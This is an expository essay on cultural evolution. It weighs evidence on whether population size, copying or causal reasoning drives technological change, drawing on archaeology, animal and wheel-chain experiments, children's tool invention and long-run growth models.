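Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported the population size explanation, including the Oceanian study. In the other six, population size made no detectable difference once researchers considered the alternatives. Four of those six found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people tend to make more specialised equipment.

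Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly not found this pattern. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* mentions that population size may matter more once people produce food. If so, this would be a problem for the population view of prehistory, because hunter-gatherers made all the inventions in dispute.

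Henrich and colleagues blame the way researchers counted hunter-gatherer populations. Their theory concerns everyone who shares information, which may include many more people than a single group. Measuring each group's toolkit against its own population is a bit like expecting a small American city to have fewer kinds of tools than a large one. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in the western United States as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money.

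The population figures were also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of them with counts from a more careful source, and only one matched. For the North Foothill Yokuts of California, the two estimates were 360 and 3,900. Errors this large could hide a real effect.

This is a strong answer to the negative studies, but if a census can't show how many people shared information in nineteenth-century California, nobody can expect to know the number in Africa 80,000 years ago. Supporters of the population view have instead used the DNA of living people to estimate how many ancestors those people had at different times. One well-known analysis found that Europe was relatively densely populated when art and new tools became common there. But Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates in which Europe's population was at its lowest then, and Africa's was shrinking when similar changes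 began there.

Klein and Teresa Steele tested the idea using shells instead of genes. People gathering shellfish tend to take the largest first, so heavier collecting leaves smaller shells. Shells from ancient rubbish heaps on the South African coast were large throughout the Middle Stone Age, including the time of the early beads, and became smaller in the Later Stone Age. This suggests that population growth didn't produce the beads, at least on that coast, though shell size is weak evidence about contact between groups. Population growth may still have helped produce the later acceleration.

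Neanderthals are another disputed case. *On the antiquity of language* attributes their relatively simple culture to their small population, which in Europe was about a tenth that of the modern humans who came after them. This could well be true, but nobody can compare a large Neanderthal population with a small one to see whether the larger one had a more complex culture.

The two sides also disagree about who learns from whom. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size therefore has little effect on skill. Henrich and colleagues answer that people learn first from their parents but later copy someone more skilled. Aka men in central Africa, for example, say they learned most of their skills from their parents, but they also learn from great elephant hunters. They have also recently taken up the crossbow, which their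 parents couldn't have taught them to use.

A study of weaving in Tonga has tested this part of the theory more directly. Adrian Bell measured how well women learned an unfamiliar technique and found that their results followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed. Bell also used the results to estimate how much skill was lost in copying and how much the learners varied, and concluded that skills could plausibly decline if the teachers weren't good enough. The technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but died out after European contact, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. Bell's results support the mechanism, but they can't show that it caused any particular change in the Stone Age.

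### What animals learn but don't invent alone

If larger groups simply produce more inventions, other social animals should benefit from living in larger groups too, and to some extent they do. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* (Whiten, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which six groups of chimpanzees tried to get juice from a container outside their enclosure. The best tool was a folded tube with a valve at one end. To use it, a chimpanzee had to unfold the tube, unscrew the valve and suck.

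The experimenters taught the technique to one chimpanzee in each of three groups. Within ten hours, 7 of the 18 others could open a tube and drink through it, and another 5 could drink through a tube that someone else had opened. In the groups without a trained animal, 2 of 25 chimpanzees opened a tube, but neither used it as a straw. Five chimpanzees tested alone also failed, although they had only two hours each.

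One of the untrained groups eventually solved the problem through accident and imitation. A male called BN found a tube that a female had already opened, and drank through it. Later he watched another male, NI, unscrew the valve, and combined the two steps. NI had known how to open the tube but not how to drink through it, which he learned from BN. Muthukrishna and Henrich consider this kind of recombination a main source of human innovation.

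Bumblebees can also learn from each other what they don't discover by themselves. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red one to reach sugar water. No bee solved the box alone, even when colonies had access to it over as many as 24 days. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first push. But 5 of 15 other bees learned both steps from the demonstrators without a reward for the first.

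By a common definition, these bees had acquired cumulative culture, since they learned something too difficult for any of them to invent. But that definition seems too broad, because the experimenters did the inventing. The chimpanzees did the inventing themselves, but they had plenty of time with suitable materials, and only one group of three succeeded.

Whiten and colleagues also gave chimpanzees a set of shelves with 16 ways to get food, some much harder than others. In an hour, groups found 4.3 times as many solutions as lone animals. A group has more members to make discoveries, so this doesn't mean that each chimpanzee became more inventive. The extra discoveries didn't lead the chimpanzees to steadily harder techniques, whereas groups of young children did progress to harder levels. Henrich and colleagues cite a similar effect in the wild, where chimpanzee communities with more females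 have more cultural traditions. Numbers and contact therefore help chimpanzees as well as people, so numbers alone are unlikely to explain the difference between the two species.

### Culture without a ceiling

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that researchers have misidentified what sets human culture apart. They compared it with animal traditions, epigenetic inheritance (in which offspring inherit chemical changes that affect how genes work) and parental effects (in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young). They concluded that accumulation and accurate copying both occur in other species, so neither can explain why human culture is so powerful.

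ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* gives some of the evidence that in other animals, too, each generation can start from what the last one left. When a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to found a colony, she takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new garden. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus is now genetically different from its wild relatives. Humpback whales change their songs, pass them between groups and make them more complicated over time.

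But ant gardens and whale songs have not developed into other kinds of practice. Morgan and Feldman think that all the animal systems they examined eventually reach a limit, while human culture can keep going, which they call open-endedness. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction between bounded and unbounded evolution in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*. A culture is unbounded if it can continue to produce new and useful things with no limit fixed in advance. It can become "taller", by adding more improvements to one tradition, and "wider", by developing more kinds of tradition. They argue that only human culture has changed from bounded to unbounded.

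Morgan suggests that other animals are limited by how they think about what they are doing. When he makes breakfast for his sons, he has to get out the bowls and pots, add the ingredients in the right amounts, cook them and serve the result. Each part has its own goal and steps, which he must do in the right order. People can place one such procedure inside another and remember very long sequences. An animal that can't imagine a subgoal could copy accurately and still never build an elaborate technique.

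*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how far chimpanzees and ancient toolmakers nested one routine inside another. Chimpanzees did so least, makers of Oldowan tools did so more, and makers of Acheulean tools did so most. This supports the individual-mind version of the claim, because nested planning has to happen in a single brain. It doesn't support Baron-Cohen's date, because the ability seems to have grown over a very long time, much as Pinker would expect, and was already well developed in people who made handaxes.

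It also can't explain the pace of invention. Morgan and Feldman mean that human culture has no fixed limit, but they don't claim that every society keeps advancing, and a small or isolated group may be unable to keep what it invents. The handaxe makers could nest their actions more deeply than any chimpanzee, but they made much the same tool for more than a million years.

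## Must people understand a technology to improve it? The experiments

Archaeologists often treat a complicated tool as a sign that its makers could reason well. That inference is unreliable if people can improve a tool without understanding how it works. Pinker expects better tools to come from people who understand cause and effect, while Boyd and colleagues think people mostly copy what has worked and keep the occasional lucky change. Researchers can't watch a technology such as the kayak develop over centuries, so they have recreated the process on a small scale in the laboratory.

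### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, published the best-known of these experiments in 2019. They asked university students in Lille, France, to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The wheel spins more easily when the weights are near the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia. It also gets a better start when its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side, but this requires moving the top and right-hand weights outwards, which raises the moment of inertia.

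The students worked alone, in chains of five. Each had five attempts, choosing positions on a computer while an experimenter adjusted the real wheel. The next student in the chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds, but never met that student. To measure understanding, the researchers then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would roll faster.

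Across 14 chains, the first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap in four handovers. The students' understanding didn't improve. The first students answered an average of 4.6 questions out of 10 correctly and the fifth answered 4.5, when guessing would have given about 3.3.

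Derex and his colleagues then ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next one, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when". The theories made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both properties. Another 15 got one about keeping the weights close in, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who inherited a correct theory about only one property did better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the other. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they rarely saw the other property's effect.

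Even without a theory, the students tended to put the centre of mass in the middle or in the useful quarter of the wheel, so they weren't working blindly. Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques." The result for understanding is imprecise. The researchers' estimate of the change per generation ranged from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.25, so they could have missed a real gain of one point over the whole chain.

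### The same wheel in Lyon and Gothenburg

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the wheel in Lyon and came to the opposite conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They use "technical reasoning" to mean the ability to work out how physical objects will behave, often without putting it into words. The team explained in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they suspected the Lille test was at fault. It had offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right equally often could have chosen it a third of the time.

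The Lyon team wrote two new tests, each with 24 questions and four possible answers, and dropped the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The longer tests are an improvement, but the flaw in the old test explains less than it seems to, because an answer that is always wrong should lower scores in every generation. It might hide a small rise in understanding, but it wouldn't cancel a large one.

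A later wheel experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Wheel speed and participants' understanding both rose again, and the solutions grew more alike. People could have used reasoning to fill in what was missing, but any process that keeps faster wheels will also make the solutions more alike, because few arrangements are fast.

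Even if the Lyon result is right, it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. People who inherit good wheels see better examples and may learn from them, so the wheels may have improved before the understanding did. The Lille result doesn't rule out a role for reasoning either. If all five students arrive with the same rough intuitions and use them, reasoning can contribute at every step while the average test score stays flat. Neither trend is enough to identify what caused the improvement, so each team could fit the other's results into its own theory.

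The teams were also defending different claims. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, the anthropologists Derex and Boyd deny ever saying that reasoning plays no part. They claim that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. In *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, Osiurak, Claidière and Federico argue that people need causal understanding even to copy how someone else uses a tool. If they are right, an experiment can't test copying against reasoning, because people who copy are also reasoning.

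The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks the argument needs a clearer definition of technical reasoning. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, she asks whether it is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. Brain scans show activity in particular regions when people watch tools in use, but she points out that ordinary reasoning could also produce this activity. She also criticises the other side for treating copying only as behaviour, without asking what happens in the copier's mind. Children in Vanuatu copy the useless steps in a procedure more faithfully than American children do, so researchers cannot assume that Stone Age learners reasoned about tools as Western students do.

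A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports that wheels again got faster over the generations. The speed of a person's wheel was linked to the quality of the theory they wrote, graded from 0 to 4, but the team found no link to their score on the ten pairs of wheels. Theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. The team concludes that the Lille test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

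They may be right about the test, but the theories are a doubtful replacement for it. Each person had read the previous person's theory, so people could copy a good sentence down the chain without their understanding improving. Someone who inherited a fast wheel with its weights close to the center could also write a decent theory just by describing it. The analysis also left out the fifth generation, whose theories were worse. Högberg and colleagues attribute the drop to poor motivation, because these participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

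### Taking away the pattern

A better way to find out what reasoning contributes is to make it useless and see whether people still improve the technology. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, with 900 people online, in two experiments with 90 chains each. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group saw four sliders and no wheel, but each setting earned the same money as the matching wheel. A third group saw the same sliders, but the researchers had shuffled the payments among the settings. A good setting stayed good for the whole chain, but people could not use it to predict what any other setting would earn. They could improve only by finding a better setting by chance and passing it on.

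The first experiment rewarded fast wheels. Many people began by placing all the sliders at equal distances, which happened to pay well when payments depended on the wheel's performance. To remove this advantage, the second experiment made one weight heavier and rewarded the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The table shows the average gain per generation. The highest possible payment for one attempt was 40 pence.

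| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders, wheel's payments | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders, shuffled payments | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

Payments rose even in the shuffled group, which is the clearest evidence so far that people can improve something without any understanding of it. The pattern in the wheel's payments still made a large difference to earnings. Among those who saw only sliders, the group with the wheel's payments earned about 11 pence more per attempt than the shuffled group in the first experiment, and about 4 pence more in the second. Four handovers in the shuffled group added only about 5 pence in the first experiment and 4 pence in the second. In the second experiment, most of the advantage from the pattern came in the first three generations. After that, better settings lay close to ones that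 earned nothing, and a rough idea of the pattern was no longer enough to avoid the settings that earned nothing.

Saral and colleagues attribute this advantage to causal reasoning, but part of it probably has a simpler cause. On the real wheel, moving one weight by one notch usually changes the speed only a little, so settings close to a good one tend to be good. Someone who made small random changes and kept the better result would benefit from this without reasoning. Boyd's argument about small changes to a bow depends on the same property. Shuffling the payments removed that property, so it made blind tinkering harder as well as making reasoning useless. A fairer comparison would add a computer program that tinkers at random with the unshuffled sliders.

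The comparison between the first two groups doesn't have this problem. Seeing the wheel changed people's first guesses in a sensible direction, but they earned no more than people who saw only sliders. Osiurak and colleagues would expect knowledge of physical objects to help, but on this task general reasoning did just as well.

The best parallel outside the laboratory comes from the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania who hunt with bows. Interviews suggest that Hadza hunters only partly understand what makes a bow work well. The commentary *Cultural evolution* cites this as evidence that sophisticated technology can develop without complete causal understanding. But partial understanding could still have guided many of the improvements, and the interviews can't show what earlier bow makers knew.

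### Children who can copy a hook but not invent one

The difference between copying and inventing is clearer in children than in students. In 2011 the psychologist Sarah Beck and colleagues adapted a test from research on birds. A child gets a straight pipe cleaner and tries to retrieve a sticker from a small bucket at the bottom of a tall, transparent tube. The solution is to bend the end of the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket by its handle. In the version described in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, the child first practises bending pipe cleaners around a pen. If the child hasn't succeeded after a minute, the experimenter shows how to make a hook and lets the child try again.

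*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that only about 5 per cent of children under five and only about half of eight-year-olds bent the wire into a hook. Yet most children as young as four picked the hook when offered a hooked wire and a straight one. Children who had failed could also solve the problem after a demonstration. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that children can make a tool after a demonstration from about three years old.

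The children therefore knew that wire bends and that a hook would work, but they didn't think of making one. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* reports that Bushman children in southern Africa, who receive less direct instruction and more often have to make their own toys, also rarely invent the hook before the age of eight. The two populations are very different, but two aren't enough to establish that the pattern is universal.

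This supports the population view, because it shows that a group can be much more inventive than its typical member. If 20 children under five each tried the task separately, with a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would make a hook. The others could then copy it, so all of them would have the tool even though most had contributed nothing to its invention.

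This result is harder to reconcile with Baron-Cohen's picture of children who experiment for hours on their skateboards. He could reasonably object that a minute with one pipe cleaner leaves little time to experiment. But the result also doesn't support his idea that inventors are a small minority, since half of all children manage the task by eight. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving* reports that neither the number of ideas a child can come up with nor skills such as self-control predict success. The children who fail therefore don't seem to lack a general talent for having ideas.

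Young children are sometimes better at this kind of thinking than older people. *Where innovations flourish*, a review of how hunter-gatherer children learn, cites experiments in which five-year-olds did better than older children and adults at finding an unusual use for an object or considering an unlikely cause. Older people know what an object is for, and that can make it harder for them to think of other possibilities. The students in Lille who inherited half a theory had a similar problem.

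### Who copies whom

In a chain, each person learns from one other, but Henrich's model depends on people choosing the best teacher available. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested how much that choice matters. They recruited 3,450 people and gave them six images with a hidden correct order. A participant could pick any two images, and the computer swapped them if they were in the wrong order. Participants who needed fewer comparisons to sort the images earned more.

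Most participants who found a recognisable method used either selection sort or gnome sort. Selection sort compares every image with every other in a fixed sequence of 15 steps. It always works and is easy to explain. Gnome sort compares neighbours, and the next step depends on the result of the last comparison. Suppose the images start in the order B, C, A, D, E, F. Comparing B with C changes nothing. Comparing C with A swaps them. A may belong even further left, so the participant compares it with B and swaps those too. The participant then returns to where this detour began and compares C with D, D with E and E with F. That takes six comparisons instead of 15, but the participant has to remember where each detour started.

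The 150 people in the first generation worked alone; 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. The 150 made up ten groups of 15, and each group founded two populations. In one, later participants could see possible teachers' scores before choosing up to three teachers. In the other, they chose without seeing scores. After 12 generations, gnome sort had become the main method in 8 of the 10 populations where people could see scores. Selection sort was the main method in 9 of the 10 where they couldn't.

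Each pair of populations started with the same inventions, so the difference came from copying. Gnome sort was hard to learn, and about 65 per cent of people who studied a high scorer didn't become high scorers themselves. It survived because the next generation kept looking for the few who had mastered it. Thompson and colleagues also had some people practise alone for 52 rounds, as many as four generations would have had between them. The people who practised alone did worse than learners who could choose their teachers by score but better than learners who couldn't, so having others to learn from doesn't guarantee doing better than long practice alone.

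This strongly supports one part of the population view. A society can get better at a difficult task without any change in its members' minds, just by making it easier to see who does it well. But gnome sort isn't a good example of copying without understanding. Its users must follow a rule that adapts to each result, so someone who merely repeated a teacher's comparisons would fail when the images started in a different order. Selection helped people choose whom to watch, but they still had to work out what that person was doing.

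How learners are connected matters as well as their choice of teacher. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, combined human players with computer-controlled learners in a task of making virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when the population was large but only partly connected. Reasoning was also important in producing the innovations. Derex and Boyd suggest that a change in contact between groups could have triggered modern behaviour in prehistory. Their experiment makes that plausible, but it can't show whether such a change happened, and a population of players and programs is weak evidence of how many people a real society would need.

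### What a fixed goal leaves out

All these tasks came with a goal. The students in Lille knew that the wheel should go faster, and they got feedback from a computer when it did. They could move four weights, but they couldn't grease the axle, add a fifth spoke or question the goal. Högberg and colleagues object that an experiment with no room for invention can't test for it. They are right about the larger kind of invention, in which someone notices a problem that others have put up with or finds a new use for an old device. Their objection is too strong if invention means any new behaviour, since participants did find arrangements and sorting methods that nobody had shown them.

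The experiments are a fair model of how younger hunters refined Jens Reimer's rudder for the Greenland kayak, since the hunters had a design to copy and could tell whether the boat ran straighter, but a poor model of how Reimer chose the problem and thought of a rudder in the first place. They fit John Kay's flying shuttle even less well if Howes is right that nobody had thought of improving the loom, because a researcher who asks participants for a faster loom has already given them that idea.

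Short tasks distort the comparison between reasoning and copying in other ways too. Derex and Boyd point out that participants can take in a simple laboratory object at a glance and study it undisturbed, which makes reasoning look more powerful than it would be with a real kayak. But five attempts are far fewer than a craftsman makes in a lifetime, and the Lille students never handled the wheel. Some Gothenburg participants were surprised to learn that the wheel in front of them was real. A bow maker might learn things from years of handling wood and sinew that nobody could learn by moving a slider.

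The participants in the wheel and sorting experiments were also all modern adults who could read instructions, compare scores and see that a bigger number was better. Even the task with shuffled sliders required these abilities. The results show that a complicated tool is weak evidence for a clever maker, which is a serious problem for anyone who infers a new kind of mind from beads and bows, but the experiments can't show that people with much simpler minds would have made the same improvements.

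Saral and colleagues suggest that future experiments should ask people to create new technologies as well as improve existing ones, since repurposing an object or combining ideas from different fields may require more reasoning than adjusting a slider. An experiment could go further and let each group choose its own problem, but the results would be hard to score. One group might make a better fish trap and another a musical instrument, and no single scale would measure both.

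## Does more inventing effort speed up change? Long-run growth data

Economists use the growth of populations and economies as a rough measure of how fast innovations arrive, because better technology feeds more people or lets each person produce more. No single scale can directly compare inventions as different as a fish trap and a musical instrument. With growth data, we can ask whether a greater capacity to invent, meaning more people or more researchers, is enough to speed up change.

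### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that for most of history it was. In his model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make when more people use it, so two million people produce twice as many ideas as one million, and all of them can use every idea. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population:

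growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the average person's inventiveness. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that people with more than enough to live on raise more children, until income falls back to its old level. Better technology then produces more people rather than richer people. The number depends on how much land matters, because extra farmers on the same fields each grow less. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population rises with the cube of technology. Doubling the level of technology eventually supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology:

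growth rate of population = 3g × population

In Kremer's equation, population growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. Growth can't continue this way, and Kremer expected it to slow because people would have fewer children once they became rich.

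He compared the model with estimates of world population since one million BC. The table gives a selection.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth over the following period (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07 |
| 2000 BC | 27 | 0.06 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 |
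| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

A curve that uses only the size of the population accounts for between 58 and 95 per cent of the variation in growth rates, depending on how Kremer weights long periods and whether he ends the data at 1960. Before the twentieth century, growth departed furthest from the curve during disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Growth also fell below the curve after 1960, as he expected.

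The fit doesn't prove that population was the cause. Kremer acknowledges that a quantity growing exponentially over time could explain the pattern as well as population does, though he doubts that any obvious economic variable grew that way. The calendar year explains almost none of the pattern.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Some of that evidence comes from regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced fastest afterwards. Kremer compared how advanced the regions were around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

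| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia and Europe | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

In Kremer's ranking, technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians hunted and gathered with a fairly wide range of tools, and Tasmanians had fewer tools. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island. A random ranking of four regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of land area, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

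Kremer's comparison avoids some of the trouble over Tasmania's lost tools, because the smaller population would end up behind whether the Tasmanians forgot techniques or the mainlanders invented new ones after the sea rose. But the odds hold only if a region's size is unrelated to its other advantages. Africa, Asia and Europe together also had more wild cereals and large animals suitable for domestication, which could have put their people ahead even if population size had no effect on invention.

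The relevant population in the model is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even if they take centuries to arrive. The model therefore doesn't predict that populous countries will be richer or more inventive than small ones today, and China's large population around 1800 isn't a direct counterexample to it. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but had the skills and institutions to use inventions from everywhere.

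### How much the early numbers can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures to their sources. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found little sign of a smooth hyperbolic curve in newer archaeological data. He thought a single change in the growth rate around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well.

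The curve depends heavily on uncertain population estimates. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about 0.06 per cent a year from then until 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million rather than 170 million, growth instead slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year. An error of that size is plausible because nobody was counting most of the world's people at the time.

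Kremer tried three other sets of population estimates and found the same relationship in each. He also noted that the historians behind his main source seemed to expect population to level off between major inventions, so they had no reason to make up figures that fit a hyperbola. But all these estimates are guesses about the same undocumented period, so their agreement adds little evidence.

One commenter on Garfinkel's post accepts that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy but still favours continuous acceleration. A theory with several separate eras has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The separate-eras theory also fits badly after 1500, when the records are best and growth kept rising for centuries. This is a good argument against treating a single jump as the default. But although growth has clearly become much faster since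 prehistory, the data before 1500 can't show whether it sped up smoothly.

### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that growth sped up in a few abrupt steps. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson 2022) defines a "meta-innovation" as an improvement in how people make and spread innovations. Most individual innovations are small, but there are many of them, so together they produce steady growth. Hanson argues that meta-innovations have been rare and enormous, and that each one changed the growth rate.

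The earliest era was natural selection. In the last half billion years, the largest brains on Earth have doubled in size about every 30 million years. For the three human eras, Hanson measures the size of the economy, using population as a stand-in before industry. The annual rates below follow from his doubling times.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth a year | Hanson's suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
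| Early human culture | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | Copying the better behaviours of others |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 0.07% | Settled populations, linked by travel, trade and conquest |
| Industry, in the last few centuries | 15 years | 4.7% | Distant experts sharing techniques through mathematics and Latin |

Kremer's figures fit the first two eras reasonably well. In them, the population doubles five times between one million BC and 10,000 BC, or about once every 200,000 years, and then about once every 1,000 years between 5000 BC and AD 1500. But these are the same doubtful numbers, so we can't use them to choose between Hanson's steps and Kremer's curve.

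The modern data are much better, but Hanson's theory is vague about the period they cover. He says that each transition took less time than the economy took to double in the previous era. For the change from farming to industry, that limit is almost 1,000 years, so growth could accelerate gradually for several centuries and still count as a single abrupt change. He also expects another lump within about 150 years, after which the economy would double in weeks or months, but he predicts its date and size from only four past lumps.

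### Spreading ideas or creating them

Hanson also argues that all four lumps came from better ways to spread innovations rather than better ways to create them. If he is right, a society could become much more inventive without changing any faster, because most of its new ideas would not spread.

His evidence for this is thin for farming and industry, the cases that matter most. He is fairly confident about natural selection and copying, but calls his explanation for farming plausible "though hardly surely" right and his explanation for industry a bet. Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and several of their explanations involve new ways of creating things, such as the engineering profession.

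Hanson adds that language, writing, and electronic computing and communication did not change the growth rate when they appeared, although each seems a plausible meta-innovation. This is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on diffusion, because all of them help people share ideas. An essay on long-run growth for Open Philanthropy makes the same point about the printing press and the World Wide Web, which let other new ideas spread faster. If better diffusion speeds up growth, we would expect these inventions to have done so. Hanson answers that they were probably important preparations but not sufficient by themselves. That may be true, but someone who attributes faster growth to better creation of ideas could say the same about any method of invention that did not produce a jump.

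The three cases also differ in how well anyone can check them:

- Researchers disagree about when language arose, and Kremer's series has only one average growth rate for the whole period from 300,000 to 25,000 BC. Nobody can tell from these data whether growth changed when people began to talk.
- Writing appeared during a flat stretch in Kremer's series. The growth rate stays between 0.06 and 0.07 per cent a year from 4000 to 1000 BC and then doubles. Hanson is right that nothing happened at the time, but writing may have acted slowly. These numbers also come from the period that Garfinkel considers almost pure speculation.
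- Computing is recent enough to test properly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that American productivity growth recovered in the 1990s, but their figures imply that by the 2000s it was back to about its 1980s rate. This supports Hanson, at least for the first few decades.

A reader commenting on Hanson's post questions the distinction. Organisms make small errors when they copy their genes. Those errors supply new variants, and natural selection spreads the useful ones. People who copy a technique also change it slightly, then choose which versions to keep. In both cases, more copying leads to more novelty as well as wider use.

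Henrich's copying model leads to the same conclusion, because more learners means more chances of a lucky improvement. If copying errors count as inventions, as they do for Perry and colleagues, faster diffusion automatically means more inventions. To find out whether invention or diffusion mattered more in a particular period, researchers would have to count new inventions and their users separately. Griliches's corn data cover only the users, and neither count exists for prehistory.

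### The idea production function

Kremer's simple model assumes that a million people improve technology by the same percentage each year whether they start from stone hammers or steam engines. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, which economists call an idea production function. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

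new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Economists can't count ideas directly, so they usually measure A by productivity, the output a society gets from given amounts of labour and equipment.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce. If λ is 0.75, it increases the number of ideas by only 68 per cent.

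The exponent β (beta) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If β is 0, each researcher raises A by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's simple model. If β is 1, each researcher adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is more than 1, the amount each researcher adds also shrinks.

The growth rate that a society can sustain follows in three steps:

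1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of ideas is δ × L^λ / A^β.
2. This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If ideas grow at a rate x, the bottom grows at βx.
3. Set the two equal, so that λn = βx. Steady growth is therefore x = λn/β.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3 per cent a year. The stock of ideas then grows by 1 × 3 / 3, or 1 per cent a year. If research effort suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at 3 per cent, the growth rate of ideas jumps to 2 per cent and drifts back to 1 per cent. The stock of ideas ends up about 26 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. If research effort stops growing, new ideas still arrive, but their growth rate falls towards zero.

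So when β is positive, a larger research effort speeds up growth only temporarily, and steady growth requires research effort to keep increasing. Lasting acceleration requires something else as well, such as ideas that increase research effort.

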